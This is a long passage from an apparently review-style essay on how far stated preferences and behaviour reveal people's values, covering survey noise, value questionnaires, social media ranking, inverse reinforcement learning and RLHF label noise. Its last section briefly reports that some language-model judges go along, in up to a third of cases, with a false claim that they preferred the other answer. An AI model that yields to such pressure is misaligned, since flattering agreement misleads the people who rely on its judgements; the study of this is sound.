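People also change their answers within a single survey, when they have had almost no time to change their minds. In *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, Jenke and King (2026) asked people to choose between two options, such as two political candidates described by a list of features, and repeated the same question a few questions later. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% changed their answer. People seem not to notice the repetition, since none of the 9,472 respondents in earlier surveys with the same design mentioned it.

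A switching rate of about 23% has two very different explanations. If 46% of people have no preference and choose at random, half of them will switch, which gives 23%. Alternatively, nearly everyone might have a preference and act on it most of the time. Someone who picks her favourite with probability *p* will switch with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), because she can pick the favourite first and the other option second, or the reverse. If *p* is 0.87, that also comes to about 23%.

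Jenke and King prefer the second kind of explanation, that human decisions are inherently somewhat random. In four experiments, improving the question wording made no significant difference to how often people switched. In other experiments, they told people which option was better for them. For example, they said there was a three in four chance that candidate A was the better choice, and asked for votes in four separate contests. Choosing A every time gives the best chance of being right, but across eight such experiments between 45% and 66% of people chose partly at random. Some may have misunderstood the odds, and nothing was at stake. People are probably less erratic about things they have cared about for years. Even so, one changed answer is weak evidence that a person has no preference, or that a preference has changed.

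### How Schwartz's questionnaires measure values

Most of these questions concerned policies or candidates, and a person can care about freedom all her life without a settled view on who should own the power stations. Converse noted surveys in which Americans widely endorsed general principles of freedom and tolerance but often failed to apply them to specific cases. He thought many of them sincerely held both the general opinion and the specific one, and did not see that the two were connected.

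The psychologist Shalom Schwartz designed questionnaires to measure broad values. His original theory has ten, including power, achievement, security, tradition, self-direction and benevolence (caring about the people one is close to). He arranged them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. The ten form four larger groups. Self-enhancement (power and achievement) lies opposite self-transcendence (benevolence and concern for everyone), and openness to change lies opposite conservation (the wish for order, security and tradition).

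One version, the Schwartz Value Survey, asks respondents directly how far each value is a guiding principle in their lives. *On being better than average in values* describes a scale from −1 (opposed to the person's values) to 7 (of supreme importance). A more recent version, the Portrait Values Questionnaire, describes people instead. *Strangers in a Strange Land* gives the example of a man who thinks it important to be rich and to own expensive things. Respondents rate how much each of 21 such people resembles them, from 1 (not at all) to 6 (very much), without having to name any values.

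Some people give high ratings to everything. To correct for this, researchers often subtract each person's average rating from each of their ratings. A woman who rates benevolence 6 and power 4, with an average of 5, then gets the same scores, +1 and −1, as a man who rates them 4 and 2, with an average of 3. The corrected scores show which values matter more to a person than the rest, but not how much that person cares about any of them.

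### Do broad values last?

*Individual and generational value change in an adult population* followed the same people from 2008 to 2020. Correlations across nine values averaged about 0.53 between neighbouring waves and 0.44 between the first and last waves. Self-direction was the most stable value over the whole period, at 0.48, and power was the least stable, at 0.38.

The correlation between people's earlier and later values is 0.53 after one to three years, and it hardly falls over the next decade. If people had really changed that much between each pair of survey waves, and the changes had built up independently, the correlation after six intervals would have been about 0.53 to the sixth power, or 0.02. Most of the mismatch between neighbouring waves must therefore be temporary. Kiley and Vaisey, in *Measuring Change and Stability in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, similarly found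 that most of the change in Americans' answers to 183 questions on attitudes and behaviour between 2006 and 2014 was short-lived or due to measurement error.

The larger groups of values look more stable, as one would expect from averaging. *Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy* reports correlations of 0.71 to 0.78 between two waves for the four groups. Values also seem to settle with age. In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, the correlation for conservation among a group of Germans who were about 21 in 1990 rose from 0.46 between the first two waves to 0.72 between the last two, when they were in their forties.

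These figures describe people's positions relative to one another, so if everyone came to care less about power by the same amount, the correlation would still be 1. A person can also be consistently wrong, as a father might be if he said every year for twenty years that family comes first but never came home before eight.

### What other people see

Another way to check what people say about their values is to ask others who know them well, as researchers have long done for personality. *How are personality trait and profile agreement related?* compared people's descriptions of themselves with other people's descriptions of them on 30 traits, in Czech, Estonian, Flemish and German samples. Agreement was lowest on the trait called "values," which means being willing to re-examine received social, political and religious values. The average correlation was 0.32, compared with 0.56 for assertiveness.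 The trait concerns how willing someone is to re-examine values rather than which values she holds, but the result fits the idea that friends can see who speaks up at dinner more easily than what that person thinks about authority or religion. Low agreement does not show which description is mistaken.

Bardi and Schwartz (2003), in *Values and Behavior*, compared people's values with how often they did things that express those values. They collected reports of this behaviour from the people themselves and from partners or peers, who have less reason to make the answers match. The link was strong for tradition and stimulation (the love of novelty and excitement), moderate for hedonism, power, self-direction and universalism (concern for everyone), and only marginal for security, conformity, achievement and benevolence.

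Bardi and Schwartz suggested that social pressure explains much of the difference. Nobody has to go skydiving, so those who do are mostly people who love excitement, whereas nearly everyone visits a sick mother, including those who would rather not. If so, the weak link for benevolence does not show that people misreport how much they care about those close to them. It does mean that an outsider who wants to know how someone will treat his family, as the father's wife does, can learn little from his high rating for benevolence.

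### The wish to look good

A father might rate family highly because that is what good fathers say. Subtracting his average rating from each score helps only if he exaggerates everything equally. If he adds a point to benevolence alone, most of the exaggeration remains after the correction.

People tend to put admirable values first. The young Germans rated self-transcendence highest in 1990. In *Children’s personal values and their behavior in the classroom*, young schoolchildren also ranked it first and self-enhancement last, the order that researchers usually find in adults. Most people may care more about others than about success, or even small children may know which answer sounds better.

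Schwartz and colleagues (1997), in *Value Priorities and Social Desirability*, tested whether people adjust their stated values to look good. They gave people a values questionnaire and a scale meant to catch those who describe themselves as improbably virtuous. High scorers on the scale gave more weight to values that promote social harmony, such as conformity. The researchers pointed out that this may not be faking, because people who value conformity do try hard to behave as others expect and so may be answering both questionnaires truthfully. Taking the scores into account made little difference to how values related to other things. The paper's subtitle, "much substance, some style," seems a fair judgement for anonymous questionnaires, but the wish to look good could affect answers given to a spouse or an employer much more.

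### Values without reasons

People may also rate a value highly because they have never had reason to question it. Maio and Olson (1998), in *Values as Truisms*, proposed that many values are like the belief that people should brush their teeth, which almost everyone agrees with and hardly anyone has had to defend. If so, people should have few arguments ready for their values, and looking for some should unsettle them.

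Maio and Olson asked students to rate values such as equality, honesty and helpfulness, then had some of them write down their reasons for holding these values. When the students rated the values again, those who had written down reasons changed their ratings more than those who had not. The change disappeared when students already had supporting arguments available.

Wilson and Schooler could compare ratings of jams with an expert ranking, but there is no such ranking for equality, so it is hard to say whether the first or the second rating was more accurate. A student who lowers her rating after finding nothing to say for equality may have noticed that she had only been repeating a slogan, or she may have cared about equality all along and be bad at arguing. Watson's account of values favours the second rating, while on Schwitzgebel's account, ten minutes of writing should barely count.

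Given this finding, asking people why they hold a value may change the answer they first gave, especially when the value is widely shared and rarely discussed.

### Saying you would pay, and paying

Governments sometimes need to know how much people value things that aren't sold, such as a clean river. Economists ask people how much they would pay, and test the method by comparing these answers with real payments. The tendency to name more than one actually pays is called hypothetical bias.

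Murphy and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, combined 83 comparisons from 28 studies of what people said they would pay and what they actually paid. The median ratio of stated to actual payment was 1.35. The mean was higher, at 2.6, because a few studies found very large gaps. An earlier review of 29 studies by the economists John List and Craig Gallet found that people overstated what they would pay by a factor of about three on average.

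Suppose a woman says she would pay $27 to protect a wetland, but gives $20 when a collector comes to the door. This is the median ratio of stated to actual payment. She may have exaggerated to please the interviewer, or forgotten about her rent. In either case, the $20 is the better guide to what she would give up. But she may also have given less because she expected her neighbours to pay enough to save the wetland without her. Then the $20 understates how much she wants it saved, and the $27 may be closer.

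Economists have tried to remove hypothetical bias by warning people about it. In experiments by Ronald Cummings and Laura Taylor (1999), people who first heard the bias explained voted on imaginary donations much as others voted on real ones. This result is useful to a government that needs to predict payments, but it doesn't prove that the warning made people more honest about their values, because the warning also told them that researchers thought the usual answers were too high.

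Both amounts measure how much money someone will give up for the wetland, which depends on how much she has and what else she needs it for. A pensioner who gives $5 may care about the birds more than a banker who gives $500, so neither amount measures a final value.

### Wishes about treatment at the end of life

Much more depends on a stated preference when it is part of an advance directive, a document setting out which treatments a person would want if too ill to speak. Doctors may have to act on the preference years later, when the person can no longer correct it.

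*Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 59 articles on whether people's wishes about end-of-life care stay the same. In 17 of the 24 articles with usable figures, more than 70% of preferences did not change. Preferences were more stable among hospital patients and seriously ill people than among older adults in better health. They were also more stable among people who had already planned their care. Decisions to refuse treatment were generally more stable than decisions to accept it. Changes in people's health had no consistent effect.

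These studies mostly compare what people said earlier with what they said later, and some of the difference must be ordinary survey noise. Jenke and King's respondents gave the same answer twice only 77% of the time, even though they answered minutes rather than months apart. People probably think harder about a ventilator than about an imaginary candidate, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. But if 25% of a group change their answers over a year, that doesn't mean 25% have changed their values. Asking everyone twice within a few days would give a better idea of how much of the change is noise.

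A stated wish may have been accurate at the time even if it later changed. A man might write at 60 that he would rather die than live with a feeding tube, then accept one at 70 after a stroke. He may have valued independence above everything at 60 and come to value it less. Or he may have valued the same things throughout, such as his grandchildren's company, and wrongly predicted that he couldn't enjoy them with a tube. He may also have agreed because he was frightened or because his daughter was crying, in which case his decision represents him less well than what he wrote.

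Similar doubts remain even if his wish stayed the same for years. If he had refused the tube at 60, 65 and 70, he might have been wrong about life with a tube each time. A doctor could still have good reason to follow his refusal, because the case for respecting a person's decision about his own body doesn't depend on whether he predicted his feelings correctly.

### What people want to see and what holds their attention

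Social media companies observe far more of people's behaviour than any survey does. They rank posts largely by how likely a user is to engage with them, by replying, sharing or lingering, and so treat engagement as a revealed preference. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, checked whether Twitter's ranking gave people what they said they wanted.

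In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users saw both sets mixed together and said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

Overall, people liked the algorithm's tweets very slightly better, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they liked its political tweets less than those in the recent set, by 0.18 standard deviations, and its political tweets were considerably angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. In Twitter's own experiments, people had spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it, so the ranking that kept them there longer showed them political tweets they said they wanted less.

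The researchers also built a third feed from the ten tweets each person had rated highest. It contained less anger and less hostility between political sides, but mostly because users had dropped tweets from their opponents and attacks on their own side, not because they preferred fairness. About as many attacks on the other side remained. Users rated only about twenty tweets, half of them chosen by the algorithm, so they may have had few civil opponents to choose from. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) reports a more hopeful result. When young adults arranged their own news feeds, the feeds had less in common with the most engaging feed than randomly ordered feeds did, yet exposed them to opposing politics to a similar extent.

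Many Twitter users may want calm and click on angry posts out of weakness. But a woman who lingers on a furious post about her city council may think that citizens ought to know about such things, even if she would rather not read them. When a survey asks what she wants to be shown, she thinks of her comfort, so her lingering might reflect something she cares about more. Another reader may linger just as long on the same post because he can't believe how stupid it is, and the platform's record of time spent doesn't distinguish between them.

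A later study found that behaviour on the platform doesn't consistently match or contradict users' values. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) measured the Schwartz values of 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. The correlation between users' values and those in posts by accounts they followed averaged 0.30. For the values that the algorithm promoted from among those posts, the correlation was −0.15, so the algorithm tended to favour posts expressing values that users cared about less.

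People's likes and reposts also matched their stated values fairly well, with average correlations between 0.22 and 0.41 for Democrats and Republicans. Their replies did not (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans), perhaps because people often reply to disagree. These figures come from only 149 people who engaged with posts during a single day. X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, and Epstein and colleagues suggest that this could move unwelcome posts up the feed, which would provoke more replies and promote more such posts. They have not yet tested that explanation directly. If they are right, the apparent conflict between users' stated values and their behaviour is partly a result of the company's decision to give replies so much weight.

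People may not like a social media feed built from what they say they value or want. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a system that reorders feeds by the values users express in a survey, and acknowledges that these may not be what they want to see. For example, a nurse who values caring above everything may want jokes after a long shift. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), an interview helped users describe preferences they had not thought to mention. Users approved the resulting descriptions but did not prefer the feeds built from them. One problem was that the interview failed to establish which preferences mattered most, so minor ones could shut out posts that users would have liked. A company that saw only that users were disappointed might conclude that they had misdescribed what they wanted, when the descriptions were accurate and the ranking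 was at fault.

More data from the platform would not settle such cases, because different combinations of values and habits can produce exactly the same clicks. Researchers have since proved that this problem arises in general.

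## Formal results on inferring values from behaviour

Computer scientists call working out what people want from what they do inverse reinforcement learning. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that this cannot succeed on behaviour alone, even if the observer knows what a person would do in every possible situation. So if people often misdescribe their values, an observer cannot solve the problem by ignoring what they say and relying only on what they do.

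### One behaviour, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into two parts. A reward function, R, scores every action in every situation and so represents what the person wants. A planner, p, turns those wants into action, and covers the person's skill, habits, mistakes and weakness of will. Together they produce a policy, π, which lists what the person would do in each situation:

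p(R) = π

The observer sees π but not p or R, like someone who knows that two numbers add up to ten and wants to find the first.

A dieter might never buy cake at the supermarket but always eat it when a colleague brings some to the office. At least five explanations predict exactly this behaviour.

| Explanation | What he wants (R) | How he acts on it (p) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak-willed dieter | To avoid cake everywhere | Follows his wish in the shop, but goes against it when cake is in front of him |
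| Perfect maximiser | To leave cake in the shop and eat it at the office | Always does what he most wants |
| Perfect minimiser | To buy cake in the shop and refuse it at the office | Always does what he least wants |
| Creature of habit | Nothing | Keeps to the same routine whatever he wants |
| Timid cake-lover | To have cake everywhere | Loses his nerve in the shop, but follows his wish when cake is in front of him |

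Suppose that at the office the maximiser scores eating cake at 1 and refusing it at 0. He picks the higher score, so he eats. The minimiser has the opposite values, so he scores eating at −1 and refusing at 0, but he picks the lower score, so he eats too. The weak-willed dieter and the timid cake-lover are opposites in the same way. In general, if −p is the planner that treats any reward function as p would treat its negative, then (−p)(−R) = p(R). So for every explanation of a person's behaviour, there is another that gives them the opposite values and predicts the same behaviour.

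The theorem shows more generally that, for any reward function, some planner produces the observed behaviour. The proof picks a planner that outputs π whatever the reward function is. The dieter might want above all to see the office burn down, but have a planner that makes him eat cake. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result to show that, whatever someone trying to help him does, some reward function makes the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

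Watching him for longer doesn't help, because all five explanations predict the same behaviour. If he joins a slimming club, he could still be a perfect maximiser who likes both belonging to slimming clubs and eating cake at the office. If he says that he regrets the cake, he could be a perfect maximiser who also likes saying that. An observer who treats words as more behaviour can fit them into any of the explanations.

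Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to Hume's argument that nobody can work out what ought to be from what is. To call the office cake a lapse, an observer has to judge that eating it was a mistake for the man, and the record of what he ate doesn't contain that judgement. So the comparison fits, even though what a man wants looks like a fact about him.

### Why the simplest explanation is not enough

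Scientists also face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The hope is that explaining the dieter's behaviour by weak will takes a shorter program than the absurd explanations do.

The shortest program for any explanation that fits the behaviour contains a planner and a reward function, and applying the planner to the reward function gives π. A few more lines of code turn π into the perfect maximiser, by adding a reward function that gives a score of 1 to whatever π does and 0 to everything else, and a planner that picks the highest score. The perfect minimiser and the creature of habit also take only a few more lines. So none of these three explanations can be much longer than the shortest one.

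Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation is longer, because it has to record which actions are mistakes and how serious they are. For example, people offer more for goods after seeing an unrelated high number, such as the last digits of their social security number. This effect, called anchoring, seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full list of what people would pay includes the effect, but not the fact that it is a bias or how far it takes them from what they want.

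They offer this last step only as a conjecture, and it is the weakest part of the argument. A sensible explanation can be complicated and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour, especially if people really do have something like wants and weaknesses in their heads. But the same explanation with the values reversed needs only a couple of extra minus signs. That difference is so small that a different programming language could reverse it, so simplicity gives the observer no good reason to think that the dieter wants to avoid cake rather than eat it.

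Examining how a person's brain makes decisions might help us infer their values. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. The odds favour her, but his confidence suggests that he has a better hand. She may call his bet because she wants his money and is relying on the odds, or because she wants to flatter him by losing and is relying on his confidence. If we could read the procedure she follows, we could see whether she was using information about the cards or about his face. But we would first have to know which parts of her brain represent cards and which represent faces, and we don't have those labels.

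### Assumptions that would settle it

The usual solution is to assume that people are rational, so that they choose what they want. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that economists and computer scientists rely on this assumption in very similar models. It can work well. They describe how Google Maps used data from 110 million trips to infer what travellers want, taking into account traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of its routes by 16% to 24%. The assumption presumably suits route choice because drivers are rarely tempted to take a road they don't want.

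For the dieter, the same assumption selects the explanation that he always chooses what he most prefers. That explanation fits everything he does, and an assistant that relied on it would conclude that he wants cake and order more for the office. Many researchers allow for random mistakes, but he gives in every time, so his weakness still looks like a strong preference.

Others assume a model of a particular weakness and estimate the weakness's size. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) does this for people who overlook part of a problem because their attention is limited. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) covers someone who chooses badly at first because she is still finding out what is good for her. The goal there is only approximate answers, since exact ones are impossible.

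A few obvious assumptions might be enough to infer a person's values from his behaviour. A reader of Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* objected that he had used a knife that morning to make a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, which seemed enough to reject the idea that he always does what he least wants. Armstrong replied that any single absurd explanation is easy to reject, but that so many remain that rejecting them all amounts to writing out the right one by hand. He is more hopeful in *normative assumptions need not be complex*, where he argues that a simple assumption can single out even a complicated reward function. One such assumption is that a person means what he says about food.

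### Statements, regret and lies

Armstrong proposes that people's own reactions could supply the missing assumptions. In *Normative assumptions*, he imagines someone who receives either a sword or an iPhone, and says he is happy with the sword but unhappy with the iPhone. His behaviour alone doesn't show which he prefers. If we assume that expressions of regret are accurate, he prefers the sword, though he might still be trying to lie about it and failing. Once we have made that assumption, simplicity becomes useful for choosing between the remaining explanations. If he also keeps trying to get swords, the simplest one is that he wants them and acts sensibly.

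The dieter's regret works in the same way. If "I wish I hadn't eaten that" is accurate, he is not the perfect maximiser, because the perfect maximiser got exactly what he wanted. Armstrong admits that the rule needs exceptions. Someone who praises a present in front of the formal relative who gave it may not mean it, and a full list of exceptions would soon be complicated.

In *Using lying to detect human values*, Armstrong also suggests that an AI system could learn to spot lies about facts and then check what people say about their values for the same signs. He observes that people who claim values they don't hold sometimes grimace or hesitate, as they do when they lie about facts. The proposal assumes that the two kinds of lying look alike. One reader objected that most people who claim values they obviously lack believe what they are saying. The father who says he puts family first but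 comes home late would pass the test, because he is sincere.

A more basic objection is that the method starts by trusting what people say, when the question was how far to trust it. Armstrong largely concedes the point in a second post, also called *Normative assumptions*. A database of statements labelled true or false still relies on what people say, because somebody has to supply the labels. A man who misleads us by saying "I am not racist" can also mislead us by labelling that statement true.

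In the same post, Armstrong shows that whether we call behaviour a bias depends on what we think people care about. Suppose buyers offer more after hearing a high random number, and also after the seller compliments them. He would call the first a bias. The second looks less like one, and he thinks paying more for a compliment is perfectly rational if the seller's insults and compliments are going to be broadcast to the world. The behaviour is the same in each case, but we classify it differently because we think people care about their reputation but not about random numbers.

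The objection is right that no observation can justify the initial assumption that people's reports are evidence of their values. But inferring values from behaviour also requires an assumption, about how rational people are, so a sceptic gains nothing by ignoring what people say. We also need to assume only that reports are somewhat more likely to be right than wrong. We can still give less weight to a report that conflicts with the person's other statements and with what he does.

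Armstrong goes further and says that such assumptions are part of the definition of a person's values, and so are neither correct nor incorrect. The dieter's regret would then settle what the dieter values, and nobody could ask whether it was accurate. Yet Armstrong makes an exception for the polite guest because the guest doesn't really like his present. That exception makes sense only if there is already a fact about what the guest likes, which he can misstate.

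### Two processes sharing control

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show the effect one such assumption can have. They compare a social media company to a party host deciding whether to refill a bowl of crisps that a guest has emptied. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may be hoping someone takes the bowl away.

In their model, an impulsive process and a reflective process share control of a person scrolling through a feed. Each item hooks the impulsive process with probability *h*, and she then moves straight on to the next. Otherwise the reflective process decides whether to stay. After each item it wants another with probability *c*. While it still wants more, an item is worth *v* to it on average, and afterwards nothing. Every item also costs *w*, the value of whatever else she could be doing. On average:

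items viewed = 1/(1 − *c*) + *h*/(1 − *h*)

satisfaction = (*v* − *w*)/(1 − *c*) − *wh*/(1 − *h*)

The first term in each line covers the items she wants, and the second covers those she views because she is hooked. Suppose *c* is 0.8, *v* is 2 and *w* is 1, so that she wants five items and gains 1 from each.

| Chance that an item hooks her | Items viewed | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
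| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 (five in six) | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

As the feed becomes harder to put down, she views more items and enjoys the visit less. At five in six, she views ten items and her satisfaction from the visit is zero. Beyond that point, a visit would leave her worse off, so the reflective process keeps her from opening the app. A company that adjusts only *h* to get the longest sessions will therefore choose the value at which her satisfaction is zero.

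Longer sessions can also mean that she is more satisfied. If nothing hooks her but the feed interests her for longer, so that *c* is 0.9, she again views ten items, and her satisfaction is 10. The company sees the same average session length in both cases.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways to tell them apart. The company could ask people how long they had wanted to stay. If they wanted five items and viewed ten, the feed is hooking them. The company could also check whether people visit less often as their sessions grow longer, or insert a break and see how many leave at once. It would still need a theory of what a break does, because someone who leaves may have recovered her self-control, or the interruption may have annoyed her.

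The model avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's result by assuming that the reflective process's preferences are the person's own. Each item also has some value for the impulsive process, but the formula for satisfaction leaves that value out. This seems reasonable for someone who keeps scrolling at two in the morning and hates it, but it is less obviously right for someone whose reflective side disapproves of all idle pleasure.

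### How a report counts as evidence

Once we assume that reports tell us something, we can work out how much a particular one should change our minds. Suppose a researcher wants to score how much the father values time with his family, from 0 to 10. From his timetable and what she knows of similar men, her best guess is 5, with a variance of 4, which means that she expects to be out by about 2 points. He then gives himself a 9. Reports like his also have an error variance of 4. Using the standard rule for combining uncertain measurements (Bayes' theorem, with bell-shaped errors), she moves from her guess towards his report by this fraction:

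variance of her guess ÷ (variance of her guess + variance of the report's error) = 4 ÷ (4 + 4) = 0.5

Her new estimate is 7, halfway from 5 to 9. If she knows that fathers' reports run 2 points high on average, she first corrects his 9 to 7, and her estimate is 6. It would also be 6 if reports were unbiased but much less precise, with an error variance of 12, because she would move only a quarter of the way towards 9.

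She can't tell from his report which correction to make. He could report 9 because his true score is 9, or because it is 7 and he adds 2. Asking him again won't help if he adds 2 every time. Suppose he answers ten times, with independent random errors, and his answers average 9. The error variance of the average is only 0.4, so if she ignores the bias, her estimate rises to about 8.6. If his true score is 7, she is now more confident in an estimate that is further from it than the one she made after a single report.

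To find the bias, she needs data that don't share it. She could ask a group of fathers the same question both anonymously and in front of their wives. If their answers averaged 7 anonymously and 9 in front of their wives, having an audience adds about 2 points. The fathers may flatter themselves anonymously too, so she might also ask their grown-up children, who have different reasons to exaggerate.

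Real choices by the same people can also help. *Combining stated and revealed preferences* (2025) proves that researchers who have both real choices and answers to hypothetical questions can estimate what affects people's choices, even when the answers are biased in an unknown way. The method requires the answers to capture the hidden differences between people that also influence their choices. It corrects predictions of what people will do, so the researcher could use it to predict when the father will come home, but not to learn whether he thinks he should.

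Conduct can be biased too. Suppose a man remembers half of his bad meals as good. If 60% of the meals at his favourite restaurant are good, he remembers 80% as good. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) proved for a simple model of learning that his choices would follow exactly the same pattern as those of someone who remembers accurately and lives in a town where the restaurants really are that much better. An observer who sees only where they eat can't tell the two people apart, however long she watches, but she might if she could also find out how good the meals were.

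She could also change what happens to him. Biechy and colleagues show that a run of deliberate disappointments can expose one kind of bias, in which people discount bad experiences of things they already believe are good. A biased person carries on after an unbiased one would have given up. In their simulations the test took 16 disappointments in a row, which they admit would drive real people away, and they say nobody should fabricate outcomes to run it. The test also fails for some fixed biases, such as that of a man who forgets some of his good meals but remembers every bad one correctly.

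The researcher studying the father may not need to arrange anything. If his employer cuts his hours without cutting his pay and he starts coming home for dinner, his 9 becomes more believable, because the job was probably keeping him away. If he fills the free evenings with philosophy, she has reason to lower her estimate, though he might still say he is failing to live up to his values.

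## Preference judgements as training data for AI

A company that trains an AI model on people's preferences knows much less about each person than the researcher could learn about the father. It has a huge number of judgements, mostly from strangers, and rarely asks the same person about the same thing twice.

### From comparisons to scores

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with comparisons. Suppose someone asks why Lucifer is called the morning star. A language model writes two answers, and an annotator picks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these choices and use them to train a reward model, a separate model that scores answers to questions, until the answers annotators picked usually score higher than the ones they rejected. The language model then answers new questions, the reward model scores those answers in place of the annotators, and training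 makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If *r* is an answer's score, then:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The gap is 1, so the formula predicts that annotators will pick A with probability 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 73% of the time. If an annotator does pick A, training widens the gap a little. If she picks B, training narrows it by a larger amount, because the reward model had given that choice a probability of only about 27%. The prediction depends only on the gap, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same result.

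The formula allows people to be inconsistent, but it assumes that each answer has one score, the same for every annotator on every occasion. The gaps between scores must also add up. If 73% of people prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, each gap is 1, so the gap between A and C must be 2. That means 88% must prefer A to C, and if only 60% do, no set of scores fits.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes two ways people's preferences can break these assumptions. A person's preferences can form a cycle, like the stamp collector's, or people can disagree with one another. Suppose half the annotators nearly always prefer short answers and the other half nearly always prefer long ones. Overall, each kind of answer wins half the time, so the two get equal scores, as if nobody cared about length.

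Other problems can't be detected from how well the formula fits the choices. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers annotators who notice only some of the differences between two answers and otherwise fall back on habit, such as favouring a familiar format. The formula can fit such a habit perfectly, and the reward model then gives higher scores to whatever the habit favours, as if it were better. The paper shows that, without further assumptions, different combinations of reward, attention and habit explain the same choices equally well. An observer of Armstrong and Mindermann's dieter faces the same difficulty.

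### Swapping an annotator's choice

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, adapted the choice-blindness experiments to preference judgements about AI answers. Each of 50 participants compared 20 pairs of answers from a dataset that Anthropic released. After ten of the choices, a new page showed the participant's selected answer and asked them to explain why it was better, but on four of these pages the rejected answer was shown in its place.

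Participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four of theirs. One participant picked an answer that traced Lucifer's name to the brightness of Venus, then praised the other answer as "specific and accurate," although it said that Lucifer was a planet.

Wu takes this as evidence against the assumption that annotators' preferences are stable. But the participants had made their choices before the swap, and a real annotation company would have recorded those choices correctly. When they missed the swap, they were looking at one answer without the other, under a heading that said they had selected it. As with the altered surveys, missing the swap shows weak memory or commitment, not that the original choice was wrong.

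Their explanations support this reading. When participants missed a swap, 42 explanations drew on the answer that Wu had swapped in, and 69 drew on the answer the participant had originally chosen, even though the other one was on the screen. So 62% of the explanations specific enough to trace fitted the participant's real choice. Another 71 were too vague to trace, such as "Good response. I like it." These are more worrying, but a poor explanation doesn't necessarily mean the person chose badly.

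Asking people to choose again is a better test of their labels. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), researchers asked people to compare pairs of answers to questions they had previously put to ChatGPT. Only one answer in each pair drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten participants repeated 75 of the comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of cases. The figure was 74% where they had originally called one answer much better, and 59% where they had called it slightly better.

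An annotator who has a favourite in every pair and picks it 80% of the time will make the same choice twice in 68% of cases (0.8² + 0.2²). About one label in five would then go against her usual preference. This estimate is rough, because the sample was tiny and a change to "about the same" counted as a failure to repeat. It still suggests that labels are far more reliable than the 91% figure might make them seem, though a single label is fairly weak evidence.

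### What wrong labels do to a reward model

To find out how much wrong labels matter, Wu randomly reversed some of the labels in a set of 160,800 labelled pairs and trained reward models on the result. Wu measured the reward signal as the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers in a separate set of pairs with unaltered labels. The gap halved when about 16% of the training labels were wrong for a small reward model, and about 33% for one more than twenty times larger.

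Accuracy, the usual measure of a reward model's quality, is the share of pairs in which the model scores the preferred answer higher. It fell by only 0.9 percentage points when Wu reversed 10% of the labels and 4.5 points when 30% were reversed.

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, random labelling errors can shrink the gap between two scores without changing which is higher. Suppose annotators prefer A to B 90% of the time, which gives a gap of about 2.2. If we reverse a fifth of their labels at random, A wins only 74% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), and the gap more than halves, to about 1.05. A still scores higher than B, so accuracy doesn't change.

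A smaller gap is therefore not always harmful. If every gap shrank by the same proportion, the reward model would still rank all the answers correctly. But Wu found that with 30% of the labels reversed, the small reward model ranked about a fifth of the test pairs differently from one trained on the original labels. Wu also used the reward models to select the best of up to 64 answers to a question. Selection helped less as the number of wrong labels grew, and at 50%, where the labels carry no information, it was no better than picking at random. Yet the reward model's scores for the selected answers kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so a company that watched only those scores would think selection was working.

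The damage was greatest when Wu reversed labels on the pairs whose answers were closest in score, which are presumably the pairs annotators are least sure about. But Wu reversed every label in that group, whereas an undecided annotator will pick each answer about half the time, so the experiment probably exaggerates the effect of ordinary uncertainty. It's also hard to say whether real datasets have reached the point where the signal halves. Wu estimates that 10% to 15% of the original labels were already wrong, and the reversals came on top of those.

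### Language models as substitute judges

If people's labels are unreliable, a company could use a language model to compare the answers instead, which is also quicker and cheaper. Wu tested fifteen models from eight providers. Each model chose between two answers and gave its reasons. The experimenter then calmly told the model it had preferred the other answer and asked it to elaborate. Nine models almost never went along with this, and the other six went along between 4% and 33% of the time.

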